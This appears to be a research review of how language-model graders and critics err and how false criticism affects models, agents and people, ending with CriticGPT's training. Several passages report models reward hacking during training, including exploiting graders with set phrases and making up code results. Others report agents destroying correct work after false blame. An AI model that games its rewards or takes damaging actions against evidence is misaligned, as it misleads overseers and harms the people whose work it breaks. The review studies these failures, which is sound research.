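A proof can't be checked against an answer key, so the grader has to follow the argument. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to grade 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts with doctoral-level training had already checked each proof step by step. The table shows eight of the models, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

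| Grader | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.1% | 26.7% | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 33.1% | 1.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.5% | 44.8% | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 1.53 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% | 1.38 | 0.98 |
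| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 1.49 | 1.05 |

Every model accepted invalid proofs at a higher rate than it rejected valid ones. Apart from GPT-5.2, the models hardly differ in how well they distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, and differ mainly in how strict they are. GPT-5.5 rejected almost six times as many valid proofs as Claude Opus 4.8 and accepted fewer than half as many invalid ones, yet their d′ values, which measure the ability to distinguish the two, are nearly equal. A stricter prompt might therefore make Claude Opus 4.8 grade much as GPT-5.5 does, though Kong and colleagues didn't test this.

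The benchmark's design probably makes the models look more lenient than they are. Its scoring rules treat a proof with only a small, repairable slip as invalid, so a grader that misses a sign-convention error can get the same mark as one that misses a fatal gap. Kong and colleagues also chose proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so the set is harder to grade than ordinary work. But the grading prompt included an instruction to judge conservatively when a step was plausible but under-justified, which may have made the models harsher.

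In the error analysis, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless notation as real errors. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, so a single grader can be too strict about details and still miss broken arguments.

Kong and colleagues also scored the objections themselves, using a model to compare each one with the experts' notes. An objection counts as false in any of three cases:

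- It concerns a step that the experts did not mark as wrong.
- It gives a materially different reason from theirs.
- The text of the proof doesn't support it.

Extra objections to steps after the first fatal error are an exception. They count as false only if the text doesn't support them, because the experts didn't have to annotate those steps. A wrong verdict on a valid proof scores zero, but a grader that correctly judges a proof invalid gets at least half marks, however many of its objections are false.

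Even with these lenient rules, GPT-5.5's score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1 when the score took into account its reasons for rejecting them. It often rejected a bad proof without finding what was wrong with it, as GPT-4o did with buggy programs. Some objections counted as false may have identified real faults that the experts missed, but nobody measured how many.

### Essays and other open-ended work

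Automated essay markers can be both too harsh and too lenient. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities (*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, 2026). Staff had already marked the assignments out of 100, where 70 or more is a First, the top class. The team used a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts and the rest to measure errors.

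| Staff mark | Average difference in the models' marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 or more | −11.9 |

When staff marks for two assignments differed by ten points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. Some of this narrowing would happen with any second marker, because staff marks depend partly on luck and an essay with an unusually high mark would probably get a lower one from another person. But if two people spread their marks equally widely and their marks correlate at 0.7, which is within the range Corsi and colleagues cite for human markers, a ten-point gap would shrink only to about seven. At every university, the models also spread their marks less widely than staff did.

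The three models' average mark was no more accurate than the best single model's. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. Strong agreement between the models was not a sign that they were right.

Models that judge short pieces of feedback can be much more lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If 60% of a tutor model's feedback were valid, such judges would accept at least 88% of all its feedback, making the tutor look more reliable than it is.

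Graders that use a rubric, a list of criteria a response should meet, also tend to be too lenient in the results Gupta and Joshi collected. On medical answers, one weak grader marked 10.3% of unmet criteria as met and 6.8% of met criteria as unmet. On science answers, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. However, the reference verdicts came from a panel of stronger models, so any leniency the panel shared would not show up in these figures.

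### Why one agreement figure isn't enough

Most studies of essay grading report how closely a model agrees with human markers. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 such studies and found values from 0.00 to 0.97 on the most common scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of these values shows whether the model marked too high or too low. Some studies report only a correlation, which can be perfect even if the model scores every essay ten points too low.

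A small average error can hide larger errors in opposite directions. At Nottingham, Gemini marked weak work too high and strong work too low, so its marks were on average only 0.8 points below the staff's.

Accuracy on right-or-wrong questions also depends on how many of the answers are right. If 90% are right, a grader that accepts everything is 90% accurate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends balanced accuracy, which averages a grader's accuracy on right answers with its accuracy on wrong ones. This average doesn't depend on the mix of answers, but it still hides whether a grader is too harsh or too lenient. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 have balanced accuracies of 66% and 67% on the proofs above, although GPT-5.2 rejects nine times as many valid proofs.

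### Task, rubric, model or quality of the work?

Harshness depends on the model. The proof graders all judged the same work, but their rates of wrong rejection ranged from 4% to 33%. Models that were better at writing proofs also tended to grade more strictly. On 31 doctoral-level problems, skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of 0.78 with success at rejecting invalid proofs and −0.49 with success at accepting valid ones.

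Training can make the same model a harsher or more lenient grader. When Kong and colleagues trained their own grader on extra examples that were mostly invalid, the share of valid proofs it rejected rose from 34% to 43%. Adding about 1,200 valid examples cut this to 19%, while the share of invalid proofs it accepted rose only from 20% to 23%. The test set had 94 proofs, so these figures are rough.

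Harder problems make some graders harsher. GPT-5.5 rejected 47% of the valid proofs for the 31 doctoral-level problems, more than twice its overall rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 4%. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that, without an answer key, rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A grader that can't solve a problem may treat an argument it can't follow as a mistake.

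Wrong answers are also harder to reject when a stronger model writes them. The share that one grader rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became more capable. Strong models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so the wrong answers that remain are more convincing.

Corsi and colleagues tested GPT, Claude and Gemini on essay marking, trying 27 combinations of instructions with each. Supplying the university's full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points and barely changed GPT's or Claude's. An instruction not to bunch marks in the middle helped none of them and lowered GPT's and Claude's marks, which were already too low on average. Telling the models how common each grade was reduced Claude's and Gemini's errors by about half a point.

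The size of the error also varied by university. For assignments that staff had given marks of 60 to 69, the models' combined mark was off by an average of 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing and the staff's marking habits all differed, so the study can't identify the cause.

### What grading errors cost in training

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several answers to each problem and a grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the grader rejects a share r of right answers, a right answer earns 1 − r on average. If it accepts a share a of wrong answers, a wrong answer earns a. The difference is

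(1 − r) − a = 1 − r − a.

With a perfect grader, the difference is 1. With r = 0.30 and a = 0.05, it is 0.65, so the model has about two thirds of the incentive to be right that a perfect grader would give it. On MATH-500, the difference is 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. For proof grading, it would be 0.52 with GPT-5.5 and 0.34 with Claude Opus 4.8.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that if errors are random, the sign of this difference decides whether training works. If the difference is positive, the model improves, though more slowly as the difference shrinks. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model learns to give wrong answers. They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems while randomly flipping some of the rewards. Before training, the model solved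 about 13% of the test problems.

| Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | 1 − r − a | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two rows at 0.3 suggest that harsh graders do less damage than lenient ones, though the gap is only 1.4 points. This may be because the model starts out weak. Out of 1,000 early attempts, about 130 would be right. The harsh grader would reward 39 of those and no wrong attempts, while the lenient one would reward all 130 along with about 610 wrong attempts. The theory implies that lenient graders do less damage once the model solves most problems, because wrong rejections then become more common than wrong acceptances.

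Real graders make systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on arithmetic using deliberately flawed graders. When the grader rejected right answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid that format and ended up about as good as one trained with a perfect grader. Accepting wrong answers did more lasting harm. When the grader accepted answers that were close but wrong, it was accepting almost everything by about step 50, and the model stopped improving.

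When a grader accepted any response containing a particular word, the effect on training depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model mostly added "Certainly" to a normal solution, but for "python" it wrote code it couldn't run and then made up a result. Such a grader's error rate can be very low at the start of training, so testing it beforehand may not reveal the problem.

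Models have also learned to exploit real model-based graders during training. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the model's responses became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted. Huang and colleagues found that a more accurate grader isn't always harder to exploit. When they added an off-the-shelf model to recheck the rule-based checker's rejections, the trained model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then trained a grader that was more accurate on fixed test answers, but the model trained with it learned to exploit it and reached only 55.6% at its best.

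Wrong rejections do harm that the formula leaves out. If every attempt at a problem gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based checker rejected every attempt on 50% of the problems, while more careful grading rejected every attempt on only 35%. The checker was therefore rejecting the few correct attempts on some hard problems, and those attempts are especially useful for learning.

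Xu and colleagues trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck answers that the original checker had rejected. With TinyV, Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Almost all of the gain came from one of the four benchmarks, which the team built from questions whose answers are hard to check. The average on the other three barely changed, so for this model wrong rejections mostly hurt performance on the kinds of answers the checker handled badly.

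Lenient graders don't always cause training to collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families with ordinary test suites that accept some wrong programs. The share of programs that passed these tests but would fail stricter ones did not grow in any family. Close to half of the reward for those programs went to ones with real bugs, yet performance on new problems stayed within a margin set in advance. The models apparently found no simple way to produce more such programs, whereas a model can easily learn to write "Thought Process:" to get a wrong answer accepted.

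## What does a false criticism do to the person or model that receives it?

A false criticism can make a model give up a correct answer. In one 2026 experiment, a small chemistry model abandoned about a third of its correct answers when researchers told it those answers were wrong. In another, AI agents damaged finished work in 12.5% to 60% of runs, depending on the model, after someone falsely blamed that work for a problem. People reject many false comments, but few studies have recorded how people respond to comments known to be false, so it's unclear how many they accept.

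### Right answers that models give up

In an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their own answer for problems, and then answer again. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice commonsense questions, where the wrong options often look plausible.

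When the team used the answer key to stop the models from revising right answers, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the same common-sense questions. So the model could replace many of its wrong answers, and the loss in accuracy came from changing right ones.

These models are old, and later work is more encouraging. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a range of open models often corrected errors planted in their own reasoning. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), repeated rounds of self-criticism kept fixing wrong answers while spoiling few right ones. But a model can more easily decide that nothing is wrong when it reviews its own work than when someone else asserts a fault.

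*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) tests that situation directly. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions and tested it on 5,000 reactions. After each answer, they sent a fixed reply, whether or not the answer was right. The table shows results for the final version of the model, which got 41.6% right before the reply.

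| Reply to the model | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Review your work | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| There may be an issue | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Your answer is incorrect | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| An evaluator marked it incorrect | 30.1% | 5.8% |
| Your answer is correct | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| No reply, fresh attempt | 25.1% | 17.4% |

The model lost more right answers and corrected far fewer wrong ones when it was told it was wrong than when it was asked to start over.

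The model could see its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, and the reply didn't say what was wrong. A model that could recheck its steps would probably keep more of its right answers. Higher accuracy alone didn't make this model more resistant to false criticism. The last stage of training raised its first-answer accuracy from 38.9% to 41.6%, but also raised the share of right answers it abandoned from 21.5% to 32.3%.

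Other models abandoned right answers less often. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), several models were each asked "Are you sure?" about 20 of their right answers. GPT-5.2 changed four, and the others changed none. Critiques of the reasoning changed few right answers in any model. The paper suggests that stronger models are more vulnerable to doubt expressed without reasons, but four answers from one model are weak evidence for that.

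*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. The three models tested gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. They were also too reluctant to change their first answers, so whether a false criticism changes a model's answer may depend on which tendency is stronger in each case.

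### Why the same critic does more harm as work improves

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is right. The critic faults a share f of these (its false positive rate), and each false criticism spoils the answer with chance b. The critic also catches a share r of the wrong answers (its recall), and each true criticism leads to a repair with chance g. After one round of criticism and revision,

accuracy = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)rg.

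If f = 0.2, b = 0.5, r = 0.7 and g = 0.5, the round makes 10% of the right answers wrong and corrects 35% of the wrong ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 62.5%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 84.5%. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 answers.

| Accuracy before | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 175 | 62.5% |
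| 70% | 70 | 105 | 73.5% |
| 90% | 90 | 35 | 84.5% |
| 98% | 98 | 7 | 88.9% |

The critic is equally good in every row. When the work is better, it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair, which is why precision falls when faults are rare. Gains and losses balance when p = rg / (rg + fb), which is 78% here. If the rates stayed the same, further rounds would move accuracy towards 78%, whether it started above or below. A model that started at 90% would be just under 80% after three rounds.

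Equivalently, criticism helps only if its precision exceeds b / (b + g). If false criticisms spoil answers as often as true ones repair them, precision has to be above 50%. For the chemistry model, with b at 0.32 and g at 0.06, it has to be above 83%, or about five true criticisms for every false one. A critic that explained the fault would probably lead to more repairs, so it wouldn't need to be as precise.

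In practice the rates change as the work improves. The remaining faults tend to be subtler, so recall and the chance of a repair will probably fall, and the critic will start to do harm sooner than the formula suggests. Stronger models may also resist false criticism better, which would delay that harm. Also, b counts only changes that spoil the answer, so it omits needless changes that a programmer or model may make after a false complaint about code if the program still works.

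The quality of the critic matters too. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports that every model tested improved its answers by revising them in response to that judge's critiques, while a weaker judge's critiques often made the answers worse. In *CriticGen* (2026), which scored revised answers against rubrics, 27% of answers got worse with Mistral-7B-Instruct but only 4% with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Criticism was still a net benefit with Mistral, since 57% of the answers improved. The original answers evidently left plenty of room for improvement, and the formula predicts a gain in that case.

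Training can also reduce the damage. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that often changed right answers to wrong ones after critique. After training on critiques written by a stronger model, it corrected its answers to six of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

### Agents that undo finished work

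An agent that accepts a false criticism may delete files or alter a running service, as well as change an answer. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces 365 tasks in which an agent starts with correct work and then receives a message blaming that work for a problem. The workspace contains evidence that supports the work, but the agent cannot access the facts that would disprove the accusation, for example because they are on another company's system. The agent should therefore leave the work alone and ask for the missing information.

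In one task, an infrastructure leader blames an approved security certificate setting for a fault. No replacement certificate exists, so removing the setting would break every secure connection to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the setting anyway. Three other models kept it and asked for the certificate provider to check.

The table shows six of the 14 models, all run in Anthropic's Claude Code.

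| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The two Claude models damaged the work more than twice as often as they accepted the blame. In 59% of the runs where Claude Opus 5 damaged the work, it had already cited the evidence in the work's favour. An agent's written reply to a criticism therefore does not reliably predict what it will do.

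An AI critic's comments may have less effect than these accusations, many of which came from colleagues or managers. They did the most damage when they came from someone in authority. The tasks also offer no decisive way to check whether a criticism is true, whereas a coding agent can often run a test to see whether a reported bug is real.

Telling agents to require new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%, averaged over GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score. The experiment can't show how many true criticisms the rule would lead agents to dismiss.

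### How well people check a model's comments

People can investigate a comment before acting on it, but a ready-made review also changes where they look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review short programs with planted faults. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review written by GPT-4, and some from a complete and correct list of the planted faults, which they believed an AI had produced.

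The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average. Tufano and colleagues didn't record which points were false, so this figure doesn't measure how often people accept false criticism. But if more than about 11% of the points were false, the developers must have kept some false ones.

GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone, and their comments stayed mostly on the lines that GPT-4 had flagged. The AI review seems to have replaced part of their own search rather than added to it. Their final reviews listed more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

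Starting from an AI review didn't save the developers time either, even when the review was complete and correct, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The GPT-4 group's reviews were also longer, averaging 28 sentences against 16, so the programmer who receives them has more to read.

The less precise a critic is, the more time its reader spends checking comments for each real fault. If each comment takes ten minutes to check, a reader spends 15 minutes per real fault when the critic's precision is 67%. The same critic had 14% precision with the more careful team in the first section, which raises the time to about 70 minutes.

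Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, give a more recent picture from a large software company, where they surveyed 2,590 developers and interviewed 24. Not everyone answered every question. Among those who did:

- 89% had checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant, and 4% mostly ignored them.
- 35% found AI comments inaccurate at least half the time, and 28% found them hard or slow to verify that often.
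- 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.
- 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster.

The first figure shows only that most developers check some comments. They may not check every one or judge them correctly. One interviewee described comments that looked reasonable but made no sense, which led people to change the code and introduce problems. The reported gain in speed also conflicts with the times measured in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. Tools have improved a great deal since then, which may explain the difference, but people may also misjudge how long they spend. Developers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume of code than those who did not, perhaps because those with the most to review were the most likely to use it.

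Developers on GitHub catch some of the false positives in AI reviews, as their replies show. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied about 54,000 comments by AI reviewers. Developers resolved or said they had addressed about 71% of them. In 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the design was intentional. However, only 7% of the unresolved comments had any reply, so the reasons for leaving the others are unknown.

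A ready-made code suggestion was the strongest predictor of whether developers resolved a comment. That may be because such comments are clearer or take less effort to accept. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) also points out that closing a comment's thread doesn't show that anyone fixed a fault.

### When the AI is known to be wrong

Experiments outside code review show more directly what people do with wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors decided wrongly 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Some would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no AI advice made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

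This tendency to rely too much on automated output, known as automation bias, may be weaker among professionals doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The other four all tested experts on realistic tasks, and the studies that did find the bias in that setting reported much weaker effects. Contractors who edited critiques from CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained, also removed some of the bugs it had invented.

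In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had assigned. When they had to supply the right label for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer and left more mistakes in place. A programmer who has to justify dismissing a comment might likewise accept a false one because that is easier. People with a low opinion of AI changed more labels that were already right, but they were more accurate overall because they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

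Measuring how much people trust an AI reviewer doesn't show how often they accept its bad advice. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found, in an experiment with 34 participants, that longer explanations increased trust in the reviewer. But participants who trusted it more were no more likely to follow its recommendations.

False criticism may also make reviewers' judgements more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) had four people rate a conference paper after reading the same AI critique, and they gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, the narrower spread could easily be chance, but it would also fit the critique having anchored their judgement. If it did, a false point in a shared critique could mislead several reviewers at once.

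### Do false alarms make people ignore real faults?

The longest record on this question comes from static analysis tools, such as Coverity, which search code for likely bugs without running it. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) found that more than two thirds of the papers it reviewed on static security tools mention false positives as a problem, nearly twice as many as mention the next most common complaint. *Quieting the Static* (2023) cites estimates that 18% to 86% of warnings are false, depending on the tool, and says that many organisations avoid static analysis as a result. It also says that most developers in industry still run such tools in their automated builds.

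Distrust of a tool can lead people to dismiss the real bugs it reports. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022), a practitioner's account, warns that developers sometimes label real bugs as false positives, and that novices who disagree with the tool are usually wrong. It also warns against fixing everything the tool reports, since needless changes can introduce new mistakes.

This evidence only partly applies to AI critics. It comes mostly from surveys and practitioners' experience, which can't separate the effects of false alarms from those of poor explanations or awkward software. "False alarm" also has a broader meaning in research on static analysis. *How to Find Actionable Static Analysis Warnings* (2022) counts any warning that developers don't act on as a false alarm, including true but trivial complaints about style. Some developers may therefore avoid these tools because of nitpicks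 rather than false criticisms.

A developer can put a false static analysis warning on an ignore list so that the tool won't raise it again, but a language model may raise the same false point in new words. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 17% of developers said that AI reviewers repeated mistakes at least half the time despite instructions not to. A model's fluent explanation may also make a false comment harder to dismiss quickly. But developers can question the model about its comment, and 67% of those who used AI for review had discussed comments with it.

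There are some signs that people distrust AI reviewers in the same way. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said the first versions of the company's review bot were so noisy that people would ignore it. In the survey, 45% said that at least half the time the code's author didn't engage with AI comments, and 23% said that comments needing a response went unanswered that often. Some of the ignored comments were presumably right, but nobody counted how many.

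## How can a critic be trained to report fewer false faults?

A critic can learn to report fewer false faults if its training includes enough sound work and a person or another model checks the faults it cites. In a 2026 experiment, a small critic trained only on buggy programs rejected every correct program in the test set. The methods below have cut false positives a good deal, but not to zero, and some of the best-known results rely on a model to judge whether the faults were real.

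### Why simple rewards lead to false reports

Suppose a developer plants one bug in each training program and rewards the critic whenever its review mentions that bug. If each comment has an independent 20% chance of identifying the bug, a review with one comment earns the reward 20% of the time. With five comments it's 67%, and with ten it's 89%. The other comments don't lower the reward, so the critic learns to write long lists. McAleese and colleagues saw the same pattern in their critics, where the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

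The mix of training examples also affects how often a critic reports false faults. If 80% of the examples are faulty, a critic that can't tell faulty work from sound work is right 80% of the time by always reporting a fault. But developers have good reason to use mostly faulty examples, because sound code gives a critic no practice at finding bugs.

Rewarding a critic only for its verdict also leaves its reasons unchecked. The critic has just two choices, "faulty" and "sound", and *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a random guess is right half the time. Training therefore reinforces many critiques whose reasoning is wrong. This is less of a problem when a model is trained to solve mathematics problems, because faulty steps rarely lead to the right answer.

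*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) compared several rewards for training a small model to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Rewarding correct verdicts left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning, apparently because the reward reinforced lucky guesses. When the model also had to name the right type of flaw, it learned to call nearly everything safe, since that was much easier. A poorly chosen reward can therefore make a critic too lenient as well as too harsh. Training worked better when another model judged whether the explanation identified the flaw's actual cause.

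Their final model still reported more false faults than an earlier version trained only on worked examples. The test set paired each vulnerable function with its patched version. By calculation from the published results, recall rose from 17% to 26%, and the share of patched functions in which the model wrongly reported the flaw rose from 5% to 10%. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes vulnerable functions from patched ones, stayed at about 0.65. The last stage of training therefore seems mainly to have made the model more likely to report a flaw, whether or not the function had been patched.

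### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT, from June 2024, was an early attempt to deal with false reports during training. It is a model of the GPT-4 family that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, usually Python code, and writes comments attached to passages it quotes from the answer. Its training data came mostly from the following procedure:

1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug and described the bug as if they had found it in code review. The team asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
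2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug.
3. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions. These covered whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, and whether it contained a "fake problem", which is a hallucinated fault.
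4. The contractor also gave each critique an overall rating. The instructions were to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks.

The team then trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Padding a critique with extra faults no longer automatically raises its score, because a contractor who notices a false claim will rank the critique lower.

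But a false claim only lowers the reward if the contractor recognises that it is false. A contractor who knows the inserted bug can easily see whether a critique caught it, but that knowledge doesn't help much in judging an obscure complaint about some other line. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on its other qualities, such as nitpicks. The reward model probably learned to reward critiques for finding real bugs more reliably than to penalise them for false claims.

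Inserting bugs still seems to have been worthwhile. Critics trained only on comparisons of unmodified code did much worse in automated tests scored by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors disagreed too often about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to, which made the reward model worse.

Most of the code used to train CriticGPT contained a bug, and so did all the code in the main evaluations. The results therefore show how many false claims CriticGPT adds when reviewing faulty code, but not how often it reports a fault in code that has none.

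### How the search procedure works

After training, the team added a search that uses the reward model to build and choose between critiques of different lengths. They called it Force Sampling Beam Search. It works like this:

1. The software adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four continuations.
2. The reward model scores all four, and the software keeps the best two.
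3. The software removes the ending of each one and adds another quotation marker, so that the critic has to make a further comment. The critic writes four continuations of each, which gives eight new critiques.
4. The scoring, selection and extension continue until there have been four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and each later one produces eight, so there are 28 in all.
5. The software picks the critique with the highest total, where

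total = reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages.

The bonus controls how many doubtful comments end up in the critique. The table shows made-up reward scores for the best critique of each length, and each critique's total under four different bonuses. The highest total in each column is in bold.

| Comments | Reward score | Bonus 0 | Bonus 0.3 | Bonus 0.5 | Bonus 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
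| 2 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | **2.2** | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | **2.9** | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | **3.8** |

Here the fourth comment lowers the reward score by 0.4, perhaps because the reward model gives lower scores to claims that look doubtful. The search includes the comment only if the bonus is above 0.4. Raising the bonus therefore has much the same effect as lowering the critic's threshold for reporting a fault, and the critic catches more real bugs but also makes more false claims. In the actual experiments, critiques averaged about two, three, four and five comments under the four settings, and the team used the setting with four as its default.

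A developer can change the bonus without retraining the critic, so it's a convenient way to choose an operating point. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which point was best for improving ChatGPT's training data. It was too expensive to find out, because they would have had to collect data and train a model separately for each setting.

The search can't replace the training. When the team ran it on ordinary ChatGPT with the same reward model, the critiques became more comprehensive but never reached CriticGPT's low rate of false claims. Training without the search made the critic more cautious. It made fewer false claims than ordinary ChatGPT but could miss more of the naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's output, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Ordinary ChatGPT had also had much more training. CriticGPT made fewer false claims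 and missed fewer of these bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

By contrast, *Sphinx* (2026) discourages long reviews of pull requests. Its reward measures how much of a checklist the review covers, with a penalty based on the review's length relative to the number of checklist items. This reduces the incentive to pad, but the penalty doesn't distinguish false comments from true ones missing from the checklist, so it may also discourage useful comments.

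### What CriticGPT achieved, alone and with people

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) attributes this partly to fewer nitpicks and fewer hallucinated problems. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many bugs as CriticGPT.

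CriticGPT's critiques nevertheless contained many more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than the contractors' critiques. McAleese and colleagues describe the remaining rate as "still quite high". In the published sample with the faulty folder test mentioned earlier, CriticGPT found the security hole but also objected that the code opened the file only for reading, although the task never asked for code that writes to the file.

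The team also tested contractors working with CriticGPT. Each contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, though still more than critiques by contractors working alone.

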